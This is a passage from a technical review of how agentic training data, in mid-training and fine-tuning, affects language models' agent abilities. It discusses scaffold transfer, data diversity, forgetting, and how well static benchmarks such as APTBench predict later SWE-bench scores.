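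Testing a single checkpoint isn't enough to show when an ability appeared. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), an OLMo3-32B checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens consistently generalised better than one at 4.9 trillion. A researcher who tested only the later checkpoint might have concluded that an ability hadn't appeared yet.

### When gradual learning looks sudden

Most agent benchmarks are all or nothing. SWE-bench gives no credit for finding the right file and writing almost the right repair. Suppose a task needs $n$ correct decisions in a row and the model gets each one right with probability $q$. If any mistake is fatal, the chance of solving the task is $q^n$:

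| Each decision right | Task of 10 decisions | Task of 25 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 35% | 7% |
| 95% | 60% | 28% |
| 98% | 82% | 60% |

On the longer task, improving from 80% to 90% hardly changes the score, while improving from 90% to 98% raises it by 53 points. The model may have learned steadily throughout. Pass@k can reveal the early progress, since a model that solves the task 0.4% of the time has about a 21% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the effect is weaker for them than in the table.

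The same multiplication accounts for part of the jump in Qin and colleagues' third stage. The share of attempts that produced a usable code change rose from 36.3% to 63.9%, or 1.76 times, and the share of those changes that fixed the bug rose from about 28% to 43%, or 1.53 times. Multiplied together, these increases made the final score 2.69 times as high. The final score made the change look larger than it was, but both shares did rise sharply in the stage that introduced trajectories and longer windows.

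Partial credit can show progress early. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, the warm-up on individual tests gave the model something to learn from while it still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles completely. But partial measures can also overstate a model's ability. Qin and colleagues' model made valid tool calls 97% of the time, yet failed nine out of ten tasks.

Scores can rise smoothly even under all-or-nothing scoring, because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. The curve in *daVinci-Dev* is smooth even though each task is scored as solved or unsolved, probably because the model learns to solve different tasks at different times. Scores on equally hard tasks would be more likely to jump. Claims about a minimum model size, such as the one Qin and colleagues make in *APTBench*, need the same scrutiny, especially since Chai's model with 22.8 million parameters could fix a few real bugs.

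## How varied the data must be

A model that has learned to fix Python bugs in one scaffold may not be able to fix them in another, let alone research a company or handle a customer's refund. Agentic data can vary in at least seven ways. The last column of the table gives a rough number of options for each:

| What varies | Examples | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Task domain | Bug fixing, web research, customer service | 10 |
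| Tools and call format | Calls written in JSON, XML or Python style | 5 |
| Scaffold | OpenHands, Claude Code, SWE-agent | 10 |
| Environment | A code repository, a database, a shopping site | 20 |
| Length | About 5, 20, 50 or 100 turns | 4 |
| Outcome | Success, failure | 2 |
| Model that produced the run | GLM-4.6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 |

These options make 400,000 combinations. *daVinci-Dev* recorded about 74,000 runs, but all show one model fixing bugs in one scaffold, so they cover at most 160 combinations. One run of each combination would take about 17 billion tokens, which a large developer could produce. But a model probably wouldn't learn much from a single example of each, and a hundred of each would take 1.7 trillion tokens. Each new scaffold would add 40,000 combinations, and nobody can record runs in a scaffold that doesn't exist yet.

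On the other hand, 20 well-chosen runs could include every option at least once. How much of the space a developer can leave out depends on how well training in one setting transfers to another:

$$\text{transfer} = \frac{\text{gain in a setting absent from training}}{\text{gain in the training setting}}$$

A value of 1 means the whole gain carries over, 0 means none does, and a negative value means training made the model worse in the new setting.

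### Scaffolds absent from training

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested fine-tuned coding models on SWE-bench Verified in four scaffolds. Two of these models, SWE-Lego and Nebius, had learned only from OpenHands runs, while Nex-N1 had learned from runs in many formats. The table shows how many points each model scored above the one its developers started from:

| Fine-tuned model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
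|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego | 23.6 | 21.0 | −10.0 | 29.6 |
| Nebius | 24.5 | 19.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 21.5 | 27.6 | 7.8 | 7.6 |

Training in one scaffold usually helps in others, but the amount varies widely. Transfer from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code that offers only a command line, was 0.26 for Nebius and 1.25 for SWE-Lego. SWE-Lego lost 10 points in OpenCode, which couldn't parse the model's tool calls, so most attempts contained no usable action. A little training on the right format might fix that. Nex-N1's gains were also uneven, despite its varied training data.

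Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the unevenness to fine-tuning because the starting models' scores varied by fewer points across scaffolds. The effect of fine-tuning is less clear in relative terms. Qwen3-32B, the starting model for SWE-Lego and Nex-N1, already scored 3.6 times as high in OpenHands as in mini-swe-agent, and Nex-N1 scored 3.2 times as high.

Thangarajah and colleagues also measured how well training in one scaffold transfers to others. They had GLM-4.7 plan and then fix bugs using Claude Code, and fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the 576 successful runs. The model gained 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-swe-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, so the gains in the other two scaffolds were 38% and 16% of the gain in Claude Code. They report larger gains in those two scaffolds, 7.0 and 3.4 points, when the fine-tuned model writes a plan first, but they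 compare it with a starting model that doesn't plan. When both models plan, the gains are 5.2 and 2.0 points.

They explain this by arguing that each scaffold calls for a different way of planning. As evidence, they show that a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the starting model's score from 42.8% to 57.8%. But Sonnet could explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing the plan, so the plan may have helped mainly because it contained the diagnosis.

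Mid-training has the same problem. For the model in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team recorded runs in six scaffolds. More mid-training tokens kept improving scores within a scaffold, but the gains transferred only weakly to others. Runs from OpenHands did little for performance in SWE-agent, while runs from SWE-agent helped moderately in OpenHands.

The team also tested the effect of varying tool-call templates alone. In post-training, it increased the number of templates while keeping the amount of data fixed, and SWE-bench Verified scores rose. This kind of variety is easy to produce because a program can rewrite one recording in several formats. A change of scaffold is harder to imitate by rewriting, since it also changes which actions are available and what the replies contain.

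The finished model scored between 70.6% and 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified in three scaffolds. It was less consistent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, scoring 36.2% in the best scaffold and 25.8% in Alibaba's own Qwen Code, even though its training included Qwen Code runs. *IQuest-Q1* deals with scaffolds at the end of training, by training expert models for different command-line tools and merging their weights.

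Early data probably needs to include several scaffolds but not every one that matters, because late training can adjust a model to a particular scaffold. NVIDIA's result fits this view, since mid-training on runs from many scaffolds helped more when the model was tested across several of them than when it was tested only in the usual one.

### More data or more varied data

*daVinci-Dev* reports how scores changed as its developers added data to the mid-training mix. Scores are percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, and the first row counts repeated passes over successful runs.

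| Mid-training data | Tokens | SFT | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real runs | 4.5 billion | None | 43.7 | 47.1 |
| Real runs and Python workflows | 46.4 billion | None | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| Python workflows | 41.9 billion | Strong | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| Real runs and Python workflows | 46.4 billion | Strong | 53.6 | 57.8 |
| Real runs and workflows in all languages | 73.1 billion | Strong | 56.1 | 58.5 |

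The developers conclude that real runs teach a model to interact with an environment, while workflows from many repositories supply knowledge and a wide range of code changes. They also credit the final improvement to the scale and diversity of the workflows. Both explanations are plausible, but each step added tokens as well as variety. Adding Python workflows to the real runs made the mix ten times as large, and adding other languages increased it by more than half.

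Write $S(n, v)$ for the score after $n$ billion tokens with variety $v$. The last step then combines two effects:

$$S(73, \text{all}) - S(46, \text{Python}) = \underbrace{S(73, \text{all}) - S(46, \text{all})}_{\text{more tokens}} + \underbrace{S(46, \text{all}) - S(46, \text{Python})}_{\text{more variety}}$$

The table gives only the total, 2.5 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger. One more training run, on 46 billion tokens drawn from all languages, would show how much each effect contributed.

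Even then, "variety" would mean more than programming languages, because the added set also contains some Python, reviewers' comments and a different format for edits. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python tasks, so it is a poor test of what a model learned from the other languages. The 0.7-point difference amounts to three or four of the 500 tasks, too few to support a general conclusion about diversity.

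### Task sources in fine-tuning

In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran more than 100 experiments, mostly on SFT data. In a typical experiment, they changed one part of the recipe and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 runs.

The source of the tasks mattered most. Across 95 sources, scores on a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified ranged from zero to 32.3%. No source was best on every benchmark. Synthetic bugs from SWE-smith produced the 32.3% score but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Questions from SuperUser, a help forum for computer users, produced 13.3% on the SWE-bench subset and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench.

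They then combined the best sources, dividing the runs among them:

| Model and number of runs | Sources | SWE-bench subset | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 10,000 | Best 1 | 30.7 | 4.5 |
| | Best 4 | 29.3 | 8.2 |
| | Best 8 | 28.0 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, 100,000 | Best 4 | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| | Best 8 | 49.0 | 22.9 |
| | Best 16 | 40.3 | 20.6 |

With 10,000 runs, using four sources instead of one nearly doubled the Terminal-Bench score and lowered the SWE-bench score only slightly. Chance may account for some of the Terminal-Bench gain, because what appears to be the same single-source recipe scored 6.4% on that benchmark in the earlier comparison. With 100,000 runs, eight sources were not reliably better than four, and 16 were worse. But Raoof and colleagues added sources in order of rank, so the larger mixes also contained tasks from weaker sources, and the drop at 16 may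 reflect lower quality rather than too much variety.

Variety within a source was more clearly useful. Recording more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping between 31,600 and 100,000 runs. One of the four best sources, a forum about the Tezos cryptocurrency, had only 997 distinct questions. A model rewrote these into more than 21,000 versions, and scores then kept rising over the same range, by 7.7 points on the SWE-bench subset and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench. The rewriting introduced no new underlying problems, so varying the wording and requirements seems to have been enough. But the new recipe also gave more runs to questions that a small GPT-5 model answered at greater length, so the rewriting may not explain the whole gain.

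GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of five teacher models at these benchmarks, but the model trained on its runs scored only 3.8% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 8.6% for one trained on GLM-4.7's runs. The team tested one teacher at a time, so the result doesn't show whether mixing teachers helps. Among the filters the team tried, dropping runs of fewer than five turns worked best, and not just because longer runs contain more tokens.

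*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) tested what makes one coding task good preparation for another, using 50 of the easier SWE-bench tasks. Training on finding functions in a repository helped with fixing bugs, but much less when the researchers removed the file edits from the trajectories. Writing standalone programs was worse preparation than writing documentation inside a repository. At a fixed data size, longer trajectories again worked better. Similar actions and surroundings therefore seem to matter more than whether both tasks involve writing code.

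Raoof and colleagues got a different result with RL. The best of their eight task sources was a set of single-function Python problems with no repository to explore. Training on it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the SWE-bench subset from 23.7% to 35.7%. The model had already learned to work in repositories during SFT, and RL mostly taught it to explore less and reach a fix sooner. RL on a narrow task can therefore improve a model that already has the broader skill, even if demonstrations of that task would be a poor way to teach that skill.

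The SFT experiments are only a rough guide to mid-training. The models were trained for seven passes over small datasets, then tested without any later training that could correct their faults. The limit on repeating tasks probably carries over to mid-training, because a new attempt at an old task adds little information at any stage. The ranking of sources is less likely to carry over, because a source that teaches a lot about software but uses the wrong format would do badly in an immediate test but could still be valuable in mid-training.

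### Mixing agentic data with other text

Sun and colleagues held the number of tokens fixed while changing the mix, which avoids the problem in the *daVinci-Dev* comparison. They drew training text from

$$p_\alpha(x) = \alpha\, p_{\text{skill}}(x) + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{general}}(x)$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of skill packages. After general SFT, their 1.6-billion-parameter model had these average scores:

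| Share of skills | Tool use, with Dolmino as the general text | Tool use, with SmolLM's general text |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.6 | 9.1 |
| 30% | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| 100% | 22.1 | 22.1 |

The mix of 30% skills data with Dolmino scored more than twice the 17.5 expected if each kind of text contributed in proportion to its share. It used less than a third as many skill tokens as the skills-only version. Mixes with 20% to 50% skills data scored higher than either skills or Dolmino alone, and scores fell quickly above 50%.

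The gain is large enough that it should be replicated on bigger models. The model trained on the 30% mix even outscored a 3-billion-parameter model trained on skills alone with the same SFT, which reached 33.8. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the gain, because the skills-only model scored 58.2 on general tests, close to the 58.6 of the model trained on the mix. Sun and colleagues think ordinary text helps the model apply the skills to more varied tasks.

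Jiang and colleagues found that different kinds of agentic data can also depend on one another. They changed only the mid-training data of a 4-billion-parameter model and then applied the same SFT. BFCL tests function calls, and MCP-Universe uses real tool servers:

| Mid-training data | BFCL | τ²-Bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| General text (Dolmino) | 43.1 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
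| Technical documents and code | 42.3 | 7.3 | 12.2 |
| Documents, code and native trajectories | 47.6 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| Documents, code and text written from them | 44.7 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| All of these except Dolmino | 50.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |

Native trajectories helped most with function calls, but adding them without the conversations and questions written from documents lowered the other two scores. The model trained on both kinds of data did better on every test than the model without mid-training. The full corpus is the largest of the four built from the team's own data, so its lead may come partly from its size. Size can't explain why adding trajectories alone made the model worse on unfamiliar tools, but the models are small and their scores are low, and chance could have exaggerated the differences.

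*ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open 7-billion-parameter model from Zhongguancun Academy, makes a similar case for mixing in SFT. It states that fine-tuning on agentic data alone made the model interact less reliably, and that mixing general and agentic examples throughout worked better than teaching general abilities first. It also reports substantial harm from mismatches between the tool formats in training and use. The main text gives no figures for these comparisons, so the size of the effects is unclear.

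Agentic data was a small part of ZGCM-1's training. It made up between 1.5% and 3.3% of each mid-training stage, or roughly 9 to 20 billion of about 600 billion mid-training tokens, and 3.54% of SFT examples. The finished model still scored 19.4% on BrowseComp.

### Forgetting

A model trained on a narrow set of tasks may lose abilities it had before. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that whether continued pretraining causes this loss depends on the conditions. Forgetting was substantial in some experiments, while in others next-token training preserved knowledge better than supervised adaptation.

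In Sun and colleagues' experiments, mid-training on skills changed the average score on six general tests by between −0.85 and +0.51 points. Agent trajectories did more damage in some cases. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's scores on the MMLU knowledge test:

| SFT | No mid-training | General text | Trajectories | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 54.1 | 54.2 | 50.1 | 51.6 |
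| General instructions | 52.3 | 52.4 | 52.0 | 52.5 |

The loss of about four points appears only after narrow SFT. General SFT seems to have restored the knowledge, or at least the model's ability to use it on a test. If so, a developer should judge forgetting after post-training is complete, not from the mid-trained model alone.

The larger coding models show little loss of other abilities. Mid-training in *daVinci-Dev* raised scores on three science tests by 0.4 to 2.1 points, and the 32-billion-parameter model went from 58.2% to 81.4% on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions. The science gains are too small to confirm the developers' suggestion that practice at software engineering improved the models' general reasoning, especially since there was no control trained on the same amount of ordinary text.

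*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes mid-training on trillions of tokens, mostly natural text and code. The finished model scored 87.7% on MMLU, compared with 87.9% for Alibaba's general model built from the same base, and the two differed by about a point or less on four similar tests. The Qwen team used as little synthetic data as it could, warning that too much makes a model's responses less diverse and the model harder to adapt to other tasks. Multiple-choice tests wouldn't detect either problem. A better check would be to give models trained on different shares of synthetic data the same RL on unfamiliar tasks and compare how much they improve.

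### From coding and search to agency in general

Most of the evidence on early agentic training comes from coding, with web research a distant second. *daVinci-Dev* acknowledges that it tested agentic ability on a single benchmark. Coding and web research are convenient domains because the work is mostly text and the results are easy to check. An agent that negotiates with a supplier or schedules hospital staff would have to deal with people, incomplete information and mistakes that it can't undo by restoring a file.

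Some skills clearly do transfer. Raoof and colleagues set aside five benchmarks while developing their recipe, then tested their best model, which had learned mainly from software bugs, computer help questions and cryptocurrency questions:

| Benchmark absent from development | Qwen3-32B | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Medical records (MedAgentBench) | 6.8 | 47.8 |
| Financial research (FinanceAgent-Terminal) | 9.3 | 44.0 |
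| General assistance (127 GAIA questions) | 9.7 | 23.6 |
| Function calls (BFCL-Parity) | 68.3 | 85.9 |
| Code editing (Aider Polyglot) | 28.9 | 32.4 |

The fine-tuned model can't have learned medicine or finance from this data. The largest gains came where the starting model almost always failed, so much of the improvement may come from learning to operate the scaffold and keep working until a task is finished. That transfer is useful, but it may be a one-time gain. Once a model can use a terminal reliably, more training on bug fixing might do little to improve its financial research.

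Transfer can also be uneven within a single benchmark. After mid-training and SFT, the success rate of Jiang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model on τ²-Bench rose from 9.4% to 20.8% in retail but fell from 3.7% to 1.5% in telecoms. On MCP-Universe, the model improved at browser automation, finance and location tasks, but its web search score stayed at zero. Jiang and colleagues conclude that searching in depth is a separate ability that needs its own training data. They may be right, but every model they tested scored zero on web search, including Alibaba's finished Qwen3 models. These scores can't show whether a small model lacks the skill or is improving but can't yet solve any of the tasks.

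The evidence so far supports only the claim that agentic training helps with unfamiliar tools when the work resembles the training tasks and happens through text. To test whether the benefit is more general, a developer could prepare mid-training data from ten domains and train ten models, each with one domain replaced by an equal number of tokens from the other nine. An eleventh model would train on all ten domains, and a control would be mid-trained on ordinary text. Comparing all twelve after the same post-training would show how much of the gain in each domain depends on data from that domain. If most of the gain remained without that data, developers could reasonably expect early agentic training to help with kinds of work that nobody had recorded.

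## Testing base models with questions taken from agent trajectories

A developer who adds agentic data before post-training would like to know whether it worked before starting post-training. Running the base model as an agent usually can't show this, because most base models can't operate an ordinary scaffold. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified with only the task description, and five solved nothing. The sixth, a Qwen3.5 model, solved 20.2% of the tasks, but its post-trained version ranked only fourth of the six.

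The scaffold causes part of the difficulty. With ASAP, Qin and colleagues raised the same Qwen model's score to 34.2%, and on a sample of 100 tasks it solved 24% even without any recorded opening steps. But they ran each model eight times on 500 tasks, and few developers would do 4,000 agent runs for every checkpoint. Testing a model on a set of questions with fixed answers takes much less compute.

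### What ordinary benchmarks miss

Developers can already test base models with questions from benchmarks like MMLU for knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and EvalPlus for writing short Python functions. Qin and colleagues compared about a dozen base models' scores on these benchmarks with the finished models' scores on agent benchmarks, and found weak, mostly negative correlations. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified spanned 30 points. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K while DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92, yet all three did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

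Some static benchmarks predict base models' later SWE-bench Verified rankings much better than others. Yu and colleagues compared how ten base models ranked on each benchmark with how they later ranked on SWE-bench Verified. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was −0.39 for HumanEval and 0.09 for MBPP, another test of short functions. It was 0.76 for CRUXEval-O, in which the model predicts a program's output, and 0.83 for RepoBench, in which it completes code that depends on other files.

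Yu and colleagues suggest that MBPP fails because its scores fall in a narrow range, from 67 to 86. That can't be the whole explanation, because RepoBench's range was even narrower, from 73 to 83. The content of the questions probably matters more, since completing code inside a repository, as RepoBench requires, is closer to fixing a bug there than answering MBPP's questions is.

Static scores also seem more useful within a single training run. Zhao and colleagues fitted a formula to checkpoints from before step 500,000, and it tracked the tool-use scores of later checkpoints after the same post-training. Models from different companies also differ in post-training, which weakens any link with the base model.

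In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) selected the most predictive static questions instead of using whole benchmarks, choosing 100 out of about 60,000 for each agent benchmark. They left out one of 14 models at a time, chose the questions using the other 13, and predicted the left-out model's score. The rank correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.81 over four agent benchmarks and was 0.67 on SWE-bench Verified.

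These were finished models such as Claude Opus 4.6, so the method may not work on base models, which would struggle with the many questions about following instructions. Oddly, 65 of the 100 questions selected for SWE-bench Verified test visual understanding, although the benchmark involves no images. Song and colleagues think such questions separate frontier models most sharply. If so, the method can identify a strong model without testing the skills that make it a good agent.

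### How APTBench turns a trajectory into questions

APTBench keeps the cheap question format but takes its material from agents' work. Its developers build the questions as follows:

1. They collect tasks together with a record of someone completing them. The record may be an agent's trajectory or, for installing software, the instructions that a repository's author wrote.
2. They cut the record after step $T$ and give the model everything up to that point.
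3. They take the plan or command at step $T+1$ as the right answer.
4. If the answer is a short command, the model has to write it exactly. Otherwise the developers add wrong options, usually by having another model spoil the right one. It might swap two steps, leave out a necessary one, or repeat a search that has already succeeded.
5. They put two or three solved examples before each question, so that a base model can continue the pattern.

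Bug-fixing questions are partly an exception to step 4. Their wrong plans come from later in the same trajectory, and their wrong patches are other models' real attempts that failed the tests.

The questions cover planning, action and "atomic abilities", Qin and colleagues' term for specific skills such as locating a bug or citing a source.

| Task | Ability | What the model does | Format | Input tokens | Questions |
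|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up a repository | Planning | Chooses a full setup plan | Multiple choice | 16,000–32,000 | 437 |
| | Action | Writes the next command | Completion | Under 4,000 | 1,084 |
| | Atomic | Chooses a solution to an error | Multiple choice | 4,000–16,000 | 147 |
| Fixing a bug | Planning | Chooses the next step | Multiple choice | 32,000–128,000 | 243 |
| | Action | Writes the next command | Completion | 32,000–128,000 | 241 |
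| | Atomic | Locates the bug, chooses a patch or chooses a test | Multiple choice | 4,000–64,000 | 1,575 |
| Research with a short answer | Planning | Chooses the next step | Multiple choice | 4,000–16,000 | 1,031 |
| | Action | Writes the final answer | Completion | 4,000–16,000 | 350 |
| Research with a report | Planning | Chooses an outline | Multiple choice | 4,000–16,000 | 298 |
| | Action | Chooses the best report | Multiple choice | 32,000–128,000 | 214 |
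| | Atomic | Chooses the statements that a web page supports | Multiple choice | 32,000–128,000 | 362 |

One of the setup questions concerns LD3, a machine-learning project. The question includes a seven-step plan, which begins with creating the environment and installing the required dependencies. It also includes the commands so far, which create and activate the environment, install two local packages, and then install `omegaconf` and `PyYAML`. Only the recorded next command, `pip install requests`, counts as correct.

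`requests` doesn't appear in the question, so even a Python expert would have to guess which package the author installed next. Installing another required package first would work equally well. If $m$ commands are equally sensible and the record contains one of them, even an ideal agent will match it only $1/m$ of the time. Such a limit may explain why scores on setup commands rise only from 31.6% for Qwen3-4B to 43.2% for GLM-4.5, which has about 90 times as many parameters.

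### How well the questions predict agent scores

Qin and colleagues report that APTBench correlates with later SWE-bench Verified scores much more strongly than the general benchmarks do, and that removing its longest questions strengthens the correlation further. Yu and colleagues confirmed the strong correlation on their own ten models. The Pearson correlation was 0.94 for the average software score and 0.96 for the average research score, and the rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.90.

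Ten models leave a lot of uncertainty. An approximate 95% range for a Pearson correlation $r$ among $n$ models is

$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{arctanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

which for 0.94 runs from about 0.77 to 0.99. For HumanEval, with a correlation of −0.37, it runs from −0.81 to 0.34, so we shouldn't conclude that models good at HumanEval make worse agents. The true ranges are wider, because three of the ten models are Nemotrons and two are DeepSeeks, and models from one family aren't independent.

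It's also unclear what the averages measure. The research questions predicted coding scores slightly better than the software questions did. Among 19 measures, the best predictor of SWE-bench Verified rank was how well a model wrote short answers to research questions in Chinese, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Writing the next command while fixing a bug is much closer to what the benchmark tests, but its correlation was only 0.23. With 19 measures and ten models, the highest correlation will be partly due to chance, but the pattern suggests that APTBench largely measures a model's general strength.

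That is fine for choosing between base models, but less helpful to a developer who wants to know whether agentic data improved agentic skills in particular. We also don't know how well the research questions predict performance on research tasks, because Qin and colleagues found no widely accepted benchmark for research and used SWE-bench Verified instead.

The software tasks differ greatly in quality. The table's scores come from the 14 base models in the original paper, and its rank correlations come from Yu and colleagues' ten models. The last column comes from Yu and colleagues' audit of four of the tasks. They counted a question as invalid if its official answer was wrong or wasn't the only right one.

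| Software task | Range of scores | Rank correlation | Invalid questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a setup plan | 14–90% | 0.82 | Not audited |
| Write a setup command | 10–43% | 0.84 | Not audited |
| Choose a solution to a setup error | 17–86% | 0.77 | 90.5% |
| Locate the bug | 22–34% | 0.38 | Not audited |
| Choose a patch | 24–66% | 0.83 | 27.2% |
| Choose the next step of a repair | 27–61% | 0.81 | 33.3% |
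| Write the next command of a repair | 0–30% | 0.23 | Not audited |
| Choose a test that reproduces the bug | 21–29% | 0.32 | 42.5% |

The task of locating the bug has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and most of the 14 models did little better. If the task of choosing a test also has four options, most models did little better than guessing there too. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the models from these two tasks.

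Overall, Yu and colleagues judged 727 of 1,682 questions (43.2%) invalid. In one planning question, options A and C were both "I need to run the script again", but only A counted as correct. A setup question asked how a dataset had been processed, and its official answer was to reinstall a software package. The audit relied on automated review, with code execution where necessary, so it may also contain errors.

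Kimi K2 chose the official answer to 86% of the setup-error questions, even though the audit found nine tenths of those questions invalid. It probably recognised some right answers by a cue unrelated to the problem, such as traces left when a model made a good plan worse. The patch questions have a similar weakness, because a person wrote the right option and models wrote the wrong ones.

### Size, training data and a score of zero

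Qin and colleagues conclude from APTBench that agentic ability emerges above a minimum model size. Average software scores rise from 24.3 for Qwen3-1.7B to 38.8 for Qwen3-4B, but only to 41.6 for the Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. However, SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, also scores 24.3, while Gemma 3 with 27 billion and Llama 4 Scout with 109 billion score about 35, less than Qwen3-4B. A threshold between 3 and 4 billion parameters would fit the small models, but size clearly isn't the main reason scores differ among the larger ones.

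Nearly 40% of the Qwen jump comes from the setup-error questions, where scores rose from 17.0% to 61.9%, and another 31% comes from choosing setup plans. The larger model was ahead by less than three points on locating bugs and choosing patches, and slightly behind on choosing tests. The smaller model may simply have been bad at answering this kind of multiple-choice question, which would make the threshold much less interesting.

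The paper attributes the gap between Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3 to whether their pretraining data suited agents. This is plausible, but the two models' data differs in many other ways, and only a token-matched control could isolate the effect of agentic data.

GLM-4.5 scored 0.00% on writing the next command of a repair, although it had the best score of all 14 models on setup commands. Every other model scored at least 11% on the repair task, including those with 3 billion parameters or fewer. The most likely explanation is a format failure, perhaps because GLM-4.5 put extra text around its commands or because the evaluation truncated its long inputs. The zero also affects the ranking. GLM-4.5 averages 40.3 on the software questions, below the smaller GLM-4.5-Air's 41.9, but it would have averaged 43.6 if it had matched Air's 27.0% on this task.

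### What a recorded history leaves out

Every trajectory question starts from the history of a successful attempt. The model never has to deal with a wrong edit or misleading search it made, so the questions don't test whether it can recover from its own mistakes.

Full runs can reveal such weaknesses. Qin and colleagues used ASAP to compare two base models on 100 tasks. MiMo-V2.5 produced no patch in 34% of its attempts, often after repetitive searching, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5. When MiMo submitted a patch, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 44% for Qwen. Qwen's failed patches were larger and more often broke something else. Qin and colleagues suggest training MiMo on moving from a search to an edit, and Qwen on making small, precise repairs. A developer with only multiple-choice scores would have no reason to train the two models differently.

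These questions also give no credit for good actions that the recorded agent didn't take. This is most obvious when a command has to match exactly, but it also happens with multiple choice. In one bug-fixing question, the correct answer is to rerun the script that reproduces the bug. One of the options marked wrong is to look for other tests that the change might affect, which a careful programmer could reasonably do first.

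### Checking the answers by running the code

Yu and colleagues' newer tests decide which answers are right by running the task's own tests. They start with successful trajectories from GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and replay each one to find the decisive step, the first at which the accumulated changes pass:

$$T^* = \min\{\,T : V(P_{\le T}) = 1\,\}$$

Here $P_{\le T}$ is the combined patch after step $T$, and $V$ is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The action at step $T^*$ therefore completes the repair.

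A multiple-choice version called Patch MCQ combines the trajectory's own edit with three alternatives that other models wrote for the same point and that fail the tests. The base model sees the trajectory up to that point and all four edits, can reason for up to 1,000 tokens, and picks one. It answers four times with the options in different positions, because base models tend to favour certain letters. With a single ordering, DeepSeek V4 Pro led Tencent's Hy3 by 45.6% to 42.7%, but over all four orderings, Hy3 was slightly ahead.

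These questions are much cleaner than APTBench's, but they don't rank models noticeably better. The rank correlation between scores on them and later SWE-bench Verified scores was 0.87 or 0.90, depending on the source of the trajectories, compared with 0.88 or 0.90 for APTBench. Evidently, faulty questions can still separate models that differ greatly in strength. The advantage of Patch MCQ is that its score has a clear meaning. It is the share of cases in which the model can tell a working repair from one that fails.

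It still gives no credit for a correct edit that isn't on the list. A third test, prefix-conditioned pass@K, lets the base model take over at the decisive step and write up to three steps of its own, and any change that passes the tests counts. With 16 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified trajectories, scores ranged from 27% to 78%, and the rank correlation was 0.99. On trajectories from DeepSWE, a different benchmark, it was 0.95. (Yu and colleagues also measure how likely a base model finds the decisive action, which is a likelihood measure and needs no choice or attempt at all.)

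Many base models continued the transcript with invented tool results instead of calling a tool. Yu and colleagues therefore wrote the opening characters of each tool call for the model, which raised the share of usable actions from 27% to 50% in a small trial. By the decisive step, a much stronger agent has usually found the faulty code, so the test mostly measures the ability to finish a repair rather than to find the bug.

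A base model's accuracy at choosing between good and bad answers can also predict its later results outside agentic work. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, wrote pairs of responses in medicine, law and finance, creative writing and complex instructions. In each pair, one response met every criterion and the other, of about the same length, broke one to five. On complex instructions, base models' accuracy at picking the better response correlated at 0.91 with their finished versions' scores. The method also correctly ranked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model above a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before both went through RL. But the pairs involve no tools, so they can't show that a model will make a good agent.

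### Errors in the agent scores themselves

All these correlations treat the final agent score as the truth, but that score has its own faults, including contamination. APTBench takes its questions on locating bugs, patches and tests from SWE-bench Lite, which was selected from the same benchmark as SWE-bench Verified. A base model that has memorised an official fix can recognise it among the options, and its finished version can reproduce it as an agent. Both scores then rise, which can make the test look more predictive than it is. Agentic mid-training data increases the risk, since much of it comes from the same kind of pull requests as the benchmark. Recorded opening steps can also leak answers. Qin and colleagues limited theirs to three steps because some longer openings contained parts of the official fix.

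Scaffolds are another source of error. In ASAP, switching from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 21.9% to 33.0% but lowered Qwen3-30B's from 7.4% to 4.0%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, *How good is your harness?* found that choosing the best scaffold gains about as much as choosing the best model. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found smaller differences of 0 to 8 points, but they tested only two models in three scaffolds. Token use per solved task varied far more, by a factor of up to 40.

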